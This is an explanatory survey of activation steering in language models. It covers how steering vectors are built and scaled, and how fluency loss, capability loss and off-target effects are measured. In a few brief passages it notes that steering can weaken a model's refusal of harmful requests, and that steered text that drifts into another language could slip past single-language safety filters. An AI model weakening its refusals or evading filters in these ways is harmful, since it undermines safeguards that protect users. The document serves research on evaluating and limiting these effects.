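# Fluency loss, capability damage and off-target effects of activation steering

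## What activation steering does and what it can damage

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. Researchers have used it to make text more positive or less toxic, and to make models more or less likely to flatter users or refuse requests. It takes little compute because it requires no retraining. But besides changing the steered behavior, the vector can make the text repetitive or incoherent, lower the model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and shift behaviors it was not meant to change. Levine (2026) calls the technique "often brittle and unreliable" in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians.

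### How steering works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a common size in steering research, often have 28 or 32 layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, which has 1,600 numbers in the older GPT-2-XL and roughly 4,000 in those newer models. Each layer computes a result from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the total into next-token probabilities. Because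 layers add to the residual stream and don't overwrite it, a vector added at layer 13 is still part of the total at the end unless a later layer cancels it.

Steering puts something in. At a chosen layer it replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, gave an early demonstration. They recorded a model's activations on the word "Love", subtracted its activations on "Hate", and added the difference while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because". Without steering the continuation was an insult. With steering it was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

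The equation does not specify which tokens the vector is added to. Some researchers add it at every token, some only at tokens after the user's prompt, and some only at the last token of the prompt. Two papers may therefore report the same α for very different amounts of intervention.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the change in the model's next-token scores into two parts. The direct part is what the added vector αv causes by travelling straight along the residual stream to the end, and the remainder is what the later layers do differently because their input has changed. Anyone who knows v and the model's final layer can estimate the direct part. The remainder is much harder to predict, and side effects can easily arise from it.

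### Where the vector comes from

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. It takes N pairs of examples, one showing the behavior and one not, and averages the difference between their activations:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

In the original version, both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, so most of what is unrelated to the behavior cancels out.

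A second source is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of those directions correspond to a recognizable concept. To steer with a concept's direction, a researcher scales it to length 1 and uses it as v.

Researchers can also find a vector by gradient descent, the procedure used to train the model. They freeze the model's weights, start with v at zero, and repeatedly adjust v to bring the model's output on training examples closer to what they want. In *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition, 500 steps were more than enough, probably because v contains far fewer numbers than the model.

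The source of a steering vector affects the damage it can do. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that directions from activation statistics or from pretrained features "do not directly constrain the resulting behavioral changes". CAA, for example, computes the average difference in activations between two sets of examples, without testing how the model behaves when that difference is added back in other contexts and at several times its natural size. Gradient descent does take the model's outputs into account, but only those its training objective covers.

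### How strong a push is

The number α means little on its own. A coefficient of 2 on a long vector is a bigger push than a coefficient of 5 on a very short one, and the size of either matters only against the size of the activation it lands on. The useful quantity is the relative strength: the length of αv divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer. (Length here is the ordinary Euclidean kind, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.) Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, estimates the typical length as an average r over unsteered text, which gives

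relative strength = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

Suppose the vector has length 6, α is 2, and activations at that layer typically have length 40. The added vector then has length 12, and the relative strength is 12/40, or 0.3.

Raw coefficients don't carry over between models because activations vary widely in length. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured average lengths of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. An added vector of length 10 would have a relative strength of about 0.006 in the Qwen model, where it would probably have no visible effect, and 0.29 in the Llama model, where it would be a substantial intervention. The same problem arises within a single model because the length of the residual stream changes with depth. Yet according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), papers conventionally report raw coefficients,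 even though activations also get longer as models get bigger.

Even the numerical format of the weights may matter. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports activations about 430 long at layer 10 of a Qwen model with weights compressed to four bits, against about 50 in uncompressed models. In the compressed model, α = 60 on a vector of length 1 was a relative strength of 0.14. The same α in an uncompressed model would give 1.2, a push longer than the activation itself. At 0.14, 94.2% of the steered activations' entries were within three standard deviations of the unsteered average. The researchers take this as a sign that the intervention stays in the normal range, which is a bit generous. For a bell-shaped distribution the figure would be about 99.7%, so extreme entries had become a good deal more common.

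The gap also appears in published settings. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma for the same protocol. The paper attributes most of this difference to the two autoencoders scaling their dictionary directions differently. But its steering formula already divides each direction by its own length, so the difference in activation size seems the more likely cause.

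Relative strength depends on which tokens are used to calculate the "typical" activation length. In the Qwen model, the average length was 1,577 across the prompt's tokens but only about 840 across the tokens the model generated. A push of length 1,000 therefore had a relative strength of 0.63 by the prompt average and 1.19 by the average for generated tokens. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling the push at each token to that token's own activation. Equal relative strength also does not mean equal damage. As Raj found, the layers where steering works best still differ from model to model, so each model needs its own settings.

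### Perplexity, KL divergence and LLM judges

Most measurements of damage rest on a handful of tools. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Levine defines the surprise at an outcome as minus the logarithm of its probability. Averaging that over the T tokens of a text and undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens) )

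A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20 on that text. Lower perplexity means the model found the text more predictable. Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can measure the steered model's perplexity on ordinary human text, which shows how much worse its predictions have become. Or they can measure a separate, unsteered model's perplexity on the steered model's output, which shows how odd the writing is. This second method can miss repetition, because text that repeats one word over and over is very predictable.

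KL divergence compares two probability distributions, here the model's next-token probabilities without steering (p) and with it (q):

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The sum runs over every possible next token x. The result is zero when steering changes nothing and grows as the two distributions become more different. If p splits its probability evenly between two tokens and q splits it 90 to 10, then KL(p‖q) is about 0.51 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.37, so a reported figure means little unless the order is given. KL divergence also counts every change, wanted or not. A successful vector has to change the distribution on prompts that concern the steered behavior, so changes on other prompts are better evidence of damage.

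Researchers mostly score qualities that have no formula, such as coherence or politeness, with an LLM judge, a second language model that rates each response against a written rubric. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) had one judge rate every response on 67 behaviors, each from 1 to 4. A judge from another model family then re-scored a subset, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests the scores are consistent, but both judges could make the same errors. Raj hid from the judge which model had written a response and whether steering was on, but did not check the scores against human ratings.

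The choice of scoring criteria matters as much as the choice of judge. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AxBench, a well-known benchmark in which a judge separately scores fluency, instruction following and the presence of the intended concept. The benchmark combines the scores with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any one of them makes the total zero. This prevents a steering vector from scoring well by producing fluent text that ignores the question. However, AxBench has no explicit test for changes in other behavior, so a vector that causes them can still score well.

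### Why a push in one direction touches other things

In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. A language model has a few thousand dimensions per activation and seems to represent far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks can do this by letting the directions overlap, despite the interference this causes. Researchers call this superposition.

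Levine gives an example of five concepts in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart. When concepts 1 and 2 are both fully active, the reading along direction 1 is 1.31 instead of 1, because concept 2 contributes 0.31. The same arithmetic applies to steering. Adding a vector of length 1 along direction 1 also changes the readings for the other four concepts, which is unintended. The reading for each neighbor rises by 0.31, and the reading for each of the two concepts on the far side falls by 0.81.

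With thousands of dimensions, the overlap between any two directions can be far smaller. This overlap normally causes little trouble because only a few concepts are active at once and the model's nonlinear steps can suppress small, rare interference, as Shi and colleagues explain. But steering often adds a large push, and may add it at every token, whether or not the concept belongs there, so it seems reasonable to expect some of the interference to get through.

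Only some of the spillover should make sense to a human observer. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes related concepts, like rock, paper and scissors, that share dimensions because their relationship matters. It also describes unrelated concepts, like marine biology and abstract algebra, that can share dimensions simply because they almost never come up together. A person who lists likely side effects by thinking about meaning would miss spillover between unrelated concepts.

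Superposition is only part of the explanation. Much of the detailed evidence for it comes from toy networks, and a CAA vector may not align with a single concept. If the examples of a behavior are also longer or more formal, the average difference will include length and formality too. Later layers can also amplify a small overlap or eliminate it.

### Three kinds of cost

A side effect is any unintended change that steering causes. The most obvious is a loss of fluency. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) added emotion vectors at every layer of nine small models. One family, Gemma-3, produced repetitive text such as "contentment contentment". In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, increasing the steering strength tenfold raised the perplexity of the output from 14.9 to 1,869.8.

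The second kind of damage is a loss of capability, meaning knowledge or reasoning. Turner and colleagues got encouraging results in an early test of general knowledge, but later results have been worse. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not one of the three, still fell by 10.24 points on average. This average is more reliable than the results for individual conditions. Each condition had only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear decline on their own.

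The third is an off-target effect, a change in some behavior other than the steered one. When Ong and colleagues steered a Gemma model toward thoroughness, it also became more likely to disclose uncertainty. A user might welcome that change, but the person who built the vector didn't choose it. Other off-target effects are dangerous, especially a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests.

One kind of damage from steering doesn't reliably predict another. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered two models toward various personas and tracked their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Scores fell by no more than 0.5% for all but one persona, even at strengths where the models' prose had already become incoherent. MMLU scores can hold up in such cases because each question takes only one correct token, while a coherent written answer takes hundreds.

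Checking a steered model takes several tests, and there is a sensible order for them. The first is to raise the steering strength step by step, read the output, and measure the strength at which fluency declines. The next is to test knowledge and reasoning. Repeating these measurements with random vectors of the same length shows how much of the damage any vector of that length would cause. After that come tests for changes in other behaviors, with a separate test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Some of these effects may be predictable before steering, which would save work. If the damage is too great, possible repairs are to change how the vector is applied, remove the harmful part of it, or steer only on relevant inputs. The last check is whether a prompt or some fine-tuning would have produced the same behavior with less damage.

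## How text breaks down as steering strength rises

Raising the steering strength in small steps usually has no visible effect at first, then produces the intended change. With more strength, the text keeps returning to one subject or drifts away from the question. Beyond that, the text starts to loop, include invented words or switch languages, and it eventually becomes noise. Few models go through every stage, and the range of useful strengths can be narrow.

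The steering strength at which text breaks down can depend on the prompt. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward the Eiffel Tower, using a sparse autoencoder feature at layer 15 of 32. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for ideas for starting a business, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

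Louapre then tried a range of coefficients on 50 prompts. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, followed the instruction and read fluently. At low coefficients the model behaved as if unsteered. It began to mention the tower when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation at that layer, and the scores for instruction following and fluency dropped abruptly at about the same point. At higher coefficients the model stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings like "E E E E E", presumably the start of "Eiffel". A low score for the intended concept can therefore mean that the steering is too weak or far too strong, and the only way to tell is to read the output.

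Even the best compromise was poor, at about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. At the same coefficient, some prompts produced good answers and others failed completely, so tuning the strength on only two or three prompts is likely to be misleading.

### Fixation and changes of topic

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* was a deliberate case of fixation. For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the software developer Willison asked it for pelican names, as described in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".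 These answers are grammatical, and each more or less replies to the question, so they would pass a test of fluency alone. Such fixation would be a side effect for someone who wanted a model that knew more about bridges.

According to Louapre, Anthropic's demonstration also used strengths of 5 to 10 times the highest activation observed for a feature. In the Eiffel Tower experiment's Llama model, that would mean coefficients of about 25 to 50, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Louapre found no clear reason for the difference. The two figures may not be comparable, because the models and features differed and Anthropic set the feature to a fixed value, whereas the Eiffel Tower experiment added to it.

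Steering can also change the topic of a text when the vector has nothing to do with topic. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) steered a Llama and a Qwen model toward a verb tense or an aspect such as the progressive ("is driving"). When asked for a random sentence, the unsteered Llama model wrote "The sun is shining brightly in the sky." Steering toward the future tense gave "I'm going to the store to buy some milk." Steering toward the present tense gave a response that began "I am a 25-year-old man who is a student at a university", even though the original sentence was already in the present tense.

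Klerings and colleagues measured these shifts with BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching words according to their meaning in context and gives identical texts a score of 1. They compared steered with unsteered outputs, counting only cases where the tense or aspect had changed as intended. The average score was 0.56 for random sentences, 0.69 when the model had to copy a sentence, and 0.77 when it had to rewrite one in another tense or aspect. They suggest that content changed less in the last two tasks because the prompts contained the sentence and two worked examples. Even so, when the model had to copy "He has thought about this" while being steered toward the past, it wrote "He had not thought about anything else."

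The ranking of the three tasks is more informative than the scores themselves. A change of tense lowers BERTScore even if the topic stays the same. When the request is as open as "output a random sentence", almost any disturbance might make the model produce a different sentence, so a random vector of the same length could also cause much of the shift.

A steered answer can also stay on topic but become useless. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B to follow the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, when the user contradicted it. In one case, the question was how to save money on a tight budget, and the system prompt required the present tense while the user demanded the past tense. At strength 5, the model answered in the future tense and denied that anything would help: "You will not be able to find any bargains".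 The automated compliance check counted this as a success because it found so few past-tense verbs. Across all test cases, compliance peaked at a higher strength, 7, and repetition became severe only at 10.

### Loops, fused words and other languages

Jeong compared how the nine emotion-steered models, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, fail at five relative strengths from 0.005 to 0.05. Jeong adds the vector at every layer, so in a model with 28 layers, 28 additions of 5% can add up to a change comparable in size to the activation itself.

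The first visible change can be sudden. When Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggression toward calm, raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the probability of anger, as judged by a separate emotion classifier, from 0.945 to 0.041. Beyond that point the models fell into three groups:

| Regime | Models | Text at high strength |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent change, which Jeong calls "surgical" | GPT-2 (124M), Gemma-2 (2B) | Readable, with the emotion changed |
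| Repetitive collapse | Gemma-3 (1B) | One word over and over |
| Explosive breakdown | Qwen2.5 (1.5B), Llama-3.2 (3B) | Incoherent, with Chinese words in Qwen |

Jeong tested every model except GPT-2 in both a base version and one trained to follow instructions, and the two versions always fell into the same group. The groups don't follow model size, since the smallest model stayed coherent and the largest broke down. Jeong concludes that architecture matters more than scale. The results are consistent with this, but the experiment can't properly separate the two effects because it includes only one size from each family. Jeong also attributes repetitive collapse to the limited capacity of 1-billion-parameter models, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that GPT-2 did not collapse at an eighth of that size.

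The boundaries between the groups are also imprecise. The base Gemma-2 model is classed as coherent, but its perplexity fell sharply at the highest strength, which could mean that its text had become repetitive. "Coherent" also only means coherent at strengths up to 0.05, and GPT-2 might well become incoherent at 0.1.

Steering can garble individual words. When Jeong steered the instruction-trained Gemma-3 model away from calm, it produced "hostous", apparently "hostile" with the wrong ending. Strong enough steering can presumably join two word fragments that don't belong together. The same model added emoji when steered toward happiness, but its base version did not.

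In Qwen, steering at a strength of 0.03 or more brought Chinese words into English text. Steering toward desperation produced a phrase meaning "found" or "searched", hostility produced "invade", and happiness produced "finally arrived". None of these translates the emotion's name, and Jeong infers that emotion vectors carry the experience of an emotion rather than its label. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model family and a few emotions, and a reader who already knows the emotion can find a link to many words. Even so, "found" is an odd fit for desperation. A simpler explanation is that Qwen learned from a great deal of Chinese text, and strong steering raises the probability of Chinese words that lie near the vector. Jeong also warns, reasonably, that this kind of leakage could get past safety filters that work in only one language, but the experiment did not test any filter.

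Languages also mix when the output language itself is steered. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered seven models between English, Chinese and Spanish, generating about 1.32 million outputs. At one layer of a small Qwen model, steering from Spanish toward English produced "La statement you provided contains a factual inaccuracy". Weaker steering at another layer produced fluent English.

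The steps are clearer in a small Llama model. Srivastav gave it a Spanish sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes and steered it toward English. At strength 1, it replied in Spanish that the user seemed to be talking about mice, but used the English word "clarify" in the middle of a question. At strength 2, the reply was entirely in English, but it no longer mentioned mice and said the user was quoting "a politician or public figure".

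Srivastav measured repetition and entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) at each layer and steering strength. The data include 20 full sweeps, each covering every layer of one model for one language switch. In all 20, the text broke down when later layers were steered strongly enough, with the median onset three quarters of the way through the model. Entropy fell in 19 of the sweeps.

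Late layers are probably fragile partly because a vector added near the end of the model has few layers left to counteract it, so it favors the same tokens at every step regardless of context. But the strengths in these sweeps are multiples of the distance between the two languages' activations at each layer, so the same number can mean a larger relative push in one layer than in another, which could also explain some of the fragility.

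A steered model can also score perfectly on the intended change while its text breaks down. In a test with multiple-choice science questions, every response under the strongest steering contained Chinese reasoning, as intended, but none contained a valid answer. In the Eiffel Tower model, by contrast, mentions of the tower faded as the text broke down. The results probably differ because repeated Chinese characters still count as Chinese, while a string of E's doesn't count as a mention of the tower.

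### Opposite directions and long conversations

Reversing a steering vector doesn't change its length, so its relative strength stays the same, but it often changes how much the vector damages the text. In a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, Srivastav found that 82.5% of outputs across the whole sweep switched language without heavy repetition when steered from Chinese to English, compared with 6.6% from English to Chinese. Steering toward English was easier in all eight comparisons that involved English.

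In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) found an equally lopsided pattern with values. They ran ten-turn conversations between an assistant steered with CAA and a second model that played the user, on questions such as whether to leave a stable job. One vector ran between security and self-direction (independence in one's choices). Their repetition score is the share of sentences in a response that closely resemble a sentence from an earlier turn. Qwen3 14B scored 0.09 without steering. Steering toward security raised the score to 0.74 when the user also favored security, and to 0.69 when the user argued for independence. Steering toward self-direction left it at 0.09.

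This score can miss a loop that occurs inside a single response. That may be why a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored only 0.27 in a condition where an LLM judge rated its coherence at 28.5 out of 100. The judge's rating for that condition fell from 90.3 at strength 3 to 28.5 at strength 4 and 11.6 at strength 5. Raising the strength from 4 to 5 barely changed the measured shift toward security.

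A model's usual leanings don't reliably predict which steering direction will make its text collapse. All three models in the study leaned toward self-direction, which fits the idea that text collapses when steering opposes those leanings. The other pair of values was power and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone), and all three models leaned toward universalism. Qwen broke down when steered toward power, but both Llama models broke down when steered toward universalism. Nobody can yet say in advance which direction will fail, so both need testing.

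In one conversation, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was steered toward security while the user wanted independence. Its first two answers were fluent. The third and fourth gave the same stiff advice, "it may be better for you to take the alternative job", which is the opposite of what the vector was meant to encourage. The fifth included "Lack of alternatives is lack of lack of financial risks" and then kept repeating "lack of". This is a single run, but Liscio and colleagues saw such loops throughout the conditions that collapsed, often running until the response reached its length limit. They also tried a version that weakens the steering when the activation already points in the intended direction, which delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

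### Why errors feed on themselves

The usual explanation for these loops is that a steered model predicts each token from text that includes its own output. The vector eventually leads it to produce a token it would otherwise have avoided, and that token then influences every later prediction. Models tend to continue patterns, so an odd or repeated phrase makes another one more likely. The vector also pushes the same way at every new token. The text may add to this push, since a mention of the Eiffel Tower tends to activate the Eiffel Tower feature.

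Small risks per token also add up over a long text. Suppose steering gives each token a 1% chance of being a serious slip, independently of the others. A 40-token answer then has a 33% chance of containing at least one, and a 256-token answer has a 92% chance. If each slip makes the next more likely, slips accumulate faster than this calculation assumes.

Part of this account has direct support. Klerings and colleagues varied where they added the vector while the model copied "It is snowing." Adding a past-tense vector only at the token just before the verb gave "It was snowing." Adding it throughout generation gave "It was a day". In a handful of other examples, late or prolonged steering also led to changes of topic and broken text. Longer steering does more damage, but it is also a larger intervention in total, so the result doesn't prove that errors cause further errors.

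The conversation about the job is better evidence for that. The steering strength stayed constant from the first turn to the fifth, while the text in the model's context changed. Conversation length alone can't be the cause, because the same model stayed coherent on average over ten turns without steering.

The way a program picks tokens may also contribute. Jeong and Srivastav always took the most likely token, which tends to cause loops even without steering. But Louapre picked tokens at random according to their probabilities and still got loops. Klerings and colleagues compared the two methods and found that random picking did not reliably prevent broken text.

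A more direct test would be to remove the vector once a loop has started. If the text recovered, the vector must have been sustaining the loop. If the loop continued, the damaged text was enough to keep it going, and switching steering off after detecting a problem would come too late. The length of a test matters as much as the choice of prompts. Srivastav's outputs stopped at 40 tokens, and a strength that looks safe at that length may still fail by the fifth turn of a conversation.

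## Measuring the loss of fluency

Reading the output is the surest way to notice broken text, but reading every answer at every steering strength takes too long. A practical check combines a few automatic measures with a small amount of reading. Perplexity, the most common automatic measure, can improve while the text gets worse, so it isn't enough on its own.

### Two ways to use perplexity

Of the two methods described earlier, measuring the steered model's perplexity on human text is faster and takes less compute, because the model generates no text and no judge is needed. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) used it to test a method that steers models to judge arguments by their logic and not by whether the conclusion sounds true. On web text in several languages, perplexity rose by at most 5%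 at the steering strengths they chose, and by more than 10% at much higher strengths.

They conclude that the method leaves the models' ability to generate text intact, but perplexity on human text doesn't establish that. When a model reads human text, each prediction starts from words that a person wrote, so an error in one prediction doesn't carry over to the next. A steered model could predict human text almost as well as before and still start repeating itself 200 tokens into its own answer. A rise in perplexity can also be harmless. A model steered away from swearing should assign a lower probability to text full of swearing, so the test text should have little to do with the steered behavior.

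Measuring the perplexity of steered output with an unsteered model takes longer, because the steered model must generate answers at every strength, but it tests the text users would see, including errors that build up during generation. In *VISPA* (2026), which describes a system that steers models toward chosen human values, output perplexity was 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without. The paper treats this rise of about 15% as minimal degradation. That may be right, and the paper also reports rates of repetition and gibberish, but a rise of this size can hide serious damage.

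### Why low perplexity can mean collapse

Suppose a model repeats one phrase, and the reading model gives each token a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Ordinary prose might have a geometric mean probability of 0.05 per token, for a perplexity of 20. By perplexity alone, the repeated phrase would count as far more fluent than the prose.

In Jeong's emotion-steering experiments, perplexity fell in one failure and rose in another. When the steering strength rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the perplexity of the instruction-trained Gemma-3 model's output fell from 60.5 to 19.6 as the text became repetitive. The perplexity of the base Llama-3.2 model's output rose to about 1,870. Checking only for rising perplexity would detect the Llama failure but make the Gemma failure look like an improvement.

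Gemma-2 is harder to interpret. Its instruction-trained version fell from 47.5 to 41.4, and Jeong suggests that steering may have made the text more coherent. The base version fell from 29.8 to 5.0, a steeper drop than in either Gemma-3 model. These numbers don't show which falls were improvements. The comparison is also between strong and weak steering, so it would miss any damage already present at 0.005.

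*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with an LLM judge's fluency scores across 48 combinations of models and methods, including steering, prompting and fine-tuning, and found a rank correlation of zero. A text that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the fluent question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.31. The lack of correlation was partly because fine-tuned models wrote ornate, unusual sentences, which raised perplexity without making the text less fluent. Perplexity may therefore work somewhat better for comparing different strengths of a single steering vector than for comparing such different methods.

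The lowest possible perplexity is the wrong target in any case. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), a study of models that rewrite AI text in a human style, measured 23.69 for the human reference text and 9.03 for one model's output. The sensible comparison is with the same model's unsteered answers to the same prompts, and a large change in either direction deserves a look. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, a test of whether steering could leave a hidden watermark in text, used

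distortion = | ln( steered perplexity / unsteered perplexity ) |

Steering a small Qwen model toward formal writing at a relative strength of 0.4 made its text more generic, which lowered perplexity to 0.72 times the baseline. The distortion was 0.33, the same as for a rise in perplexity to 1.39 times the baseline.

Even this two-sided measure can miss a collapse. At a relative strength of 0.6, the same model's perplexity was 1.15 times the baseline, a distortion of only 0.14, yet one completion in ten had collapsed into a loop such as "singular and singularly singular". At 0.8, the text was too degenerate to score. As the strength increased, perplexity fell below the baseline and then rose far above it, passing through a normal-looking value at 0.6. Pletenev scored the text with the unsteered version of the same model, but an independent Llama model gave almost the same ratio, 1.13, so the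 choice of scoring model wasn't the cause.

A modest rise in average perplexity could mean that one answer is useless and the rest are much less predictable than before. Suppose ten answers of equal length normally have a perplexity of 20, and one becomes a loop with a perplexity of 1.1. If the combined perplexity is 23, or 1.15 times the baseline, the other nine must have a combined perplexity of about 32.

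### Counting repetition

Repetition is easy to measure by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number. The phrase "lack of lack of lack of" contains five 2-grams, but only two are different, so its distinct-2 is 0.4. If the loop continued to 100 words, the score would fall to about 0.02.

With n = 1 this is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It was the best low-compute measure of fluency in the Macocco study, with a rank correlation of 0.81 with the judge's scores. That figure probably overstates how well the ratio works, since most of the damage in the study was crude repetition of the target concept, and the researchers doubt that the ratio would detect subtler problems. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because ordinary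 prose keeps reusing words like "the", so comparisons are only fair between answers of similar length.

Longer n-grams are less sensitive to common words. Pletenev counted a completion as collapsed if it was empty or if fewer than half of its 4-grams were distinct, and rejected any setting where more than 5% of completions had collapsed. Counting collapsed completions is better than averaging scores across all completions, because an average can look good even when a tenth of users would get nonsense. A product with many users might need a limit much lower than 5%.

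Some researchers combine repetition and perplexity in one score. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) uses

fluency-diversity rate = (distinct-2)² / ln(perplexity)

Prose with a distinct-2 of 0.95 and a perplexity of 20 scores 0.30. A ten-token phrase repeated five times, with token probabilities of 0.05 the first time and 0.9 afterwards, has a perplexity of only about 2, but its distinct-2 is 0.2 and it scores 0.06. The formula correctly scores the loop lower, but it still rewards generic text for being predictable. A low score also doesn't show whether the text was repetitive or incoherent, so distinct-2 and perplexity are more useful separately for finding a fault.

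Repetition counts miss other failures. A string of random words would get a nearly perfect score, and so would a fluent answer to the wrong question. The counts can also penalize good text, such as a song with a chorus or a table with repeated labels. This is another reason to compare each score with that of the unsteered model's answer to the same prompt.

### LLM judges of fluency and relevance

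Many LLM judges score text from 0 to 2, as in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and the Eiffel Tower experiment. A fluency score of 0 means the text is unnatural or incomprehensible, 1 means it is readable but has noticeable errors, and 2 means it is nearly perfect. A relevance score of 0 means the answer is unrelated to the instruction, 1 means it is weakly or indirectly related, and 2 means it is clearly related.

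Fluency and relevance need separate scores because text can fail on one and pass on the other. When asked to "Narrate a conflict", one model in the Macocco study described a sport played in pairs on roller blades. The sentences were fluent but didn't answer the request. The "lack of" loop in the previous section had the opposite fault, since it began as an answer to the user's question about a job. The average of the two scores could be 1 in both cases, which would hide which score was low. Relevance may also fall first, because fixation and changes of topic often appear before loops. A limit on steering strength based only on fluency would then be too high.

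Some scales combine fluency with other qualities. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a set of steering experiments on Llama, rated coherence from 1 to 5, counting both logical consistency and fluency. A middling score could mean fluent text that contradicts itself or a sensible argument in broken English.

Judges agree with people only moderately well. Macocco and colleagues scored about 1,200 texts without knowing which model or method had produced each one, then compared their scores with the judge's. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa between the judge and the humans was 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for relevance. Among the human raters, it was 0.82 on a small shared set, averaged over all the scores. For fluency, the judge and the human gave the same score about 85% of the time, but kappa is lower because most texts were fluent, which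 makes many matches likely by chance.

In 176 cases, the judge gave a relevance score of 2 where the human gave a 1, mostly because the text only elaborated on the instruction. When asked to "Explain a belief", for example, a model defined the word "belief", and the judge scored this as a full answer. A rubric can name such cases. The researchers also found that the judge agreed better with people when it gave its score before its explanation. Scoring first also cut the judge's output from about 150 tokens to 10, which matters when scoring hundreds of thousands of texts.

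Ong and colleagues' two judges agreed closely with each other, but agreement was weaker in a blind check against one human rater, who was also an author. On 15 behaviors with 20 test answers each, the correlation between judge and rater ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviors passed the researchers' threshold of 0.70. Fluency was not among the 15, so fluency scores might match human ratings more or less closely than these did. Anyone relying on a judge should score at least a few dozen answers by hand, including some from close to the point where fluency collapses.

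Their scoring method does help with coarse scales. They average all the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it, instead of taking only the most probable one. If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a 3 and 0.4 to a 4, the score is 3.4. This makes small declines visible before the most probable rating changes.

Answer length can distort all these measures. A four-word answer has little room for errors, so a vector that shortens answers can appear to improve fluency. But short texts also tend to have higher perplexity, because their first words are hard to predict with so little context. Ong and colleagues checked whether length distorted their behavior scores by estimating how each score varied with length in unsteered answers and subtracting that effect from the steered scores. The main pattern of side effects remained, and a separate model based on length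 explained only 11% to 19% of the variation. Fluency scores need their own correction. A simpler precaution is to report answer length and compare scores on equal-sized excerpts, while still checking the full answers for loops that start late.

### Finding the usable range first

Researchers should find the range of steering strengths that produces readable text before they run any other test. Otherwise, they can mistake broken text for many separate side effects. A model that only repeats "lack of" will also score badly on empathy, arithmetic and giving examples, but researchers would learn nothing from those scores beyond the fact that it is looping.

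Ong and colleagues set this range separately for each steering vector. They looked for the widest range of strengths at which every sampled answer passed two tests:

- Its perplexity under the unsteered model was at most 20% above normal.
- Its unique-content ratio, a measure of how little it repeated itself, was at least 0.3.

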